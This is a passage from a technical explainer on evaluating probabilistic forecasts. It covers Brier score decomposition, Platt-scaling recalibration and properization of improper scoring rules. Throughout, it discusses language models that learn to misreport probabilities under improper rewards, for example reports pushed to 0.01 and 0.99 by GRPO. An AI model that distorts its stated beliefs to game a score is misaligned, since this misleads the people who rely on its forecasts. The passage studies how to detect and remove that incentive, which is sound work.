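Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid bins of arbitrary width. Their method finds the corrected probabilities that best fit the outcomes, without ever giving a higher report a lower corrected probability. Miscalibration is the amount by which this correction improves the mean score. The remaining terms measure discrimination and uncertainty, and the split is exact for any proper score. In Niamey, always reporting the overall frequency of rain would have scored 0.244. The European weather centre's forecasts scored a worse 0.266, because their miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed their discrimination of 0.044. A climatology-based method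 scored 0.234, although its discrimination was only 0.032.

On mixed sets of questions, the split also depends on wording. If the evaluator rewords half the questions in each group of the worked example so that "yes" becomes "no", the honest model's Brier score stays at 0.165, but its resolution rises from 0.0225 to 0.085 and the uncertainty rises to 0.25. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, propose averaging the terms over many ways of labelling the outcomes. At a minimum, the developer should compare models on identically worded questions.

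### When recalibration can undo the damage

If distortion has harmed only reliability, the developer can correct the reports afterwards. A common method, Platt scaling, uses past outcomes to fit two numbers, a and b, in

log-odds of the corrected report = a × (log-odds of the report) + b

This reverses the simulated distortion. If training has doubled the log-odds (k = 2), then a = ½ and b = 0 turn 0.988 back into 0.9. If the bank's fraud detector has multiplied all its odds by five, a = 1 and b = −ln 5 restore the original odds.

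She has to fit a and b to the particular model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system whose Brier score improved when its developers multiplied the log-odds by √3 to correct for language models' tendency to hedge. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that applying the same factor to another set of forecasts worsened the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154.

Recalibration should be fitted and tested on separate items. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that its calibration results may be too optimistic, because the fitting data could include forecasts of the same question from other dates. Recalibration also needs known outcomes, and Platt scaling can't improve how items are ranked when a is positive. On the biology benchmark, Igoe and colleagues found that recalibration brought other models close to the trained model's calibration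 but didn't change their ability to rank hypotheses.

A single curve for converting reports back into beliefs works only if equal reports come from equal beliefs. An evaluation that divides by a baseline's Brier score breaks this condition. A belief of 0.5 leads to a report of 0.94 when the baseline forecast is 0.8, and a belief of 0.94 leads to the same report when the baseline forecast is 0.5. The developer can still recover both beliefs, but the correction must use the baseline forecast as well as the report.

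Recalibration cannot recover all the information lost when reports are pushed to 0 or 1. In the artificial task of Bereket and Leskovec, GRPO left only reports of 0.01 and 0.99. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those reports have an expected Brier score of 0.245, compared with 0.167 for honest reports. The best correction replaces them with 0.25 and 0.75, which lowers the score to 0.188. This removes nearly three quarters of the increase caused by misreporting. The rest remains because a category with a true probability of 0.55 gets the same report as one with 0.95.

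Rounding can destroy information before the reports reach 0 or 1. Stretching beliefs of 0.9 and 0.95 by k = 3 gives 0.9986 and 0.9999, and a model that reports whole percentages will report 100% for both. The developer then needs an earlier checkpoint or a new training run. Recalibration also leaves the reward unchanged, so if she continues training, the distortion may grow and she will have to refit the correction.

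### Properization

An evaluator can sometimes change the reward so that a model can't gain by misreporting. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes a general way to turn an improper score into a proper one. For each probability p, the method defines p* as the report with the best expected score under the old rule for someone with belief p. A model that reports r then receives the score that the old rule would give r*.

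If a model with belief p reports p, the evaluator scores p*, which is by definition the best report for that belief. If the model reports anything else, the evaluator scores some other report, which can't have a higher expected score, so the model gains nothing by misreporting.

Suppose an evaluator wants to use the cube of the absolute error to penalize large misses heavily. A model with belief 0.9 would get its best expected score by reporting 0.75. Under properization, the model reports 0.9, and the evaluator converts that to 0.75 before computing the cubed error. The bank that counts errors on frauds five times can do the same by multiplying the odds of each report by five before it applies the weights. In both cases different beliefs have different best reports, so the new score is strictly proper.

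*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same argument for any decision. The bank could use each report to decide whether to block a payment, then score the report by the resulting cost. An honest report is then optimal, but so is any other report on the same side of the blocking threshold, because it leads to the same decision.

Properization has the same weakness whenever many beliefs share one best report. For example, it turns the linear score into the zero-one score, because the linear score's best report is 0 for every belief below one half and 1 for every belief above it. This removes the reward for exaggerating but adds no reward for distinguishing 0.6 from 0.9.

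Sometimes no best report exists. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a forecaster who states a mean and a variance for some quantity and is scored by the squared error divided by the stated variance. She can always improve her expected score by stating a larger variance. An upper limit on the variance solves this, but the new score then depends only on the stated mean. On a yes-or-no item with a continuous score, a best report always exists.

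Medians, trimmed means and contests are harder to repair, because the best report on one item depends on the others. The theorem still applies if the model reports a single probability distribution over all the outcomes together. But models usually report a separate probability for each item, which leaves out the correlations. In the worked example, correlation changed the best stretch for the trimmed mean from 4.4 to 1.1, so an evaluator who assumed independence would make the wrong adjustment and create a new incentive to misreport. In a contest, she would also have to predict how the rivals will report. Replacing the aggregate is usually easier:

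| Purpose | Suitable aggregate | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a model | Mean proper score with an uncertainty interval, split into reliability and resolution | Medians and win rates can appear alongside, if nobody selects or pays by them |
| Selecting a model | Mean proper score over a fixed list of items, with weights set in advance | Count skipped items; if there must be a single prize, use a method designed to keep reports honest |
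| Training a model | Proper score of each report, minus the group's mean | Rescale only by a number fixed in advance |
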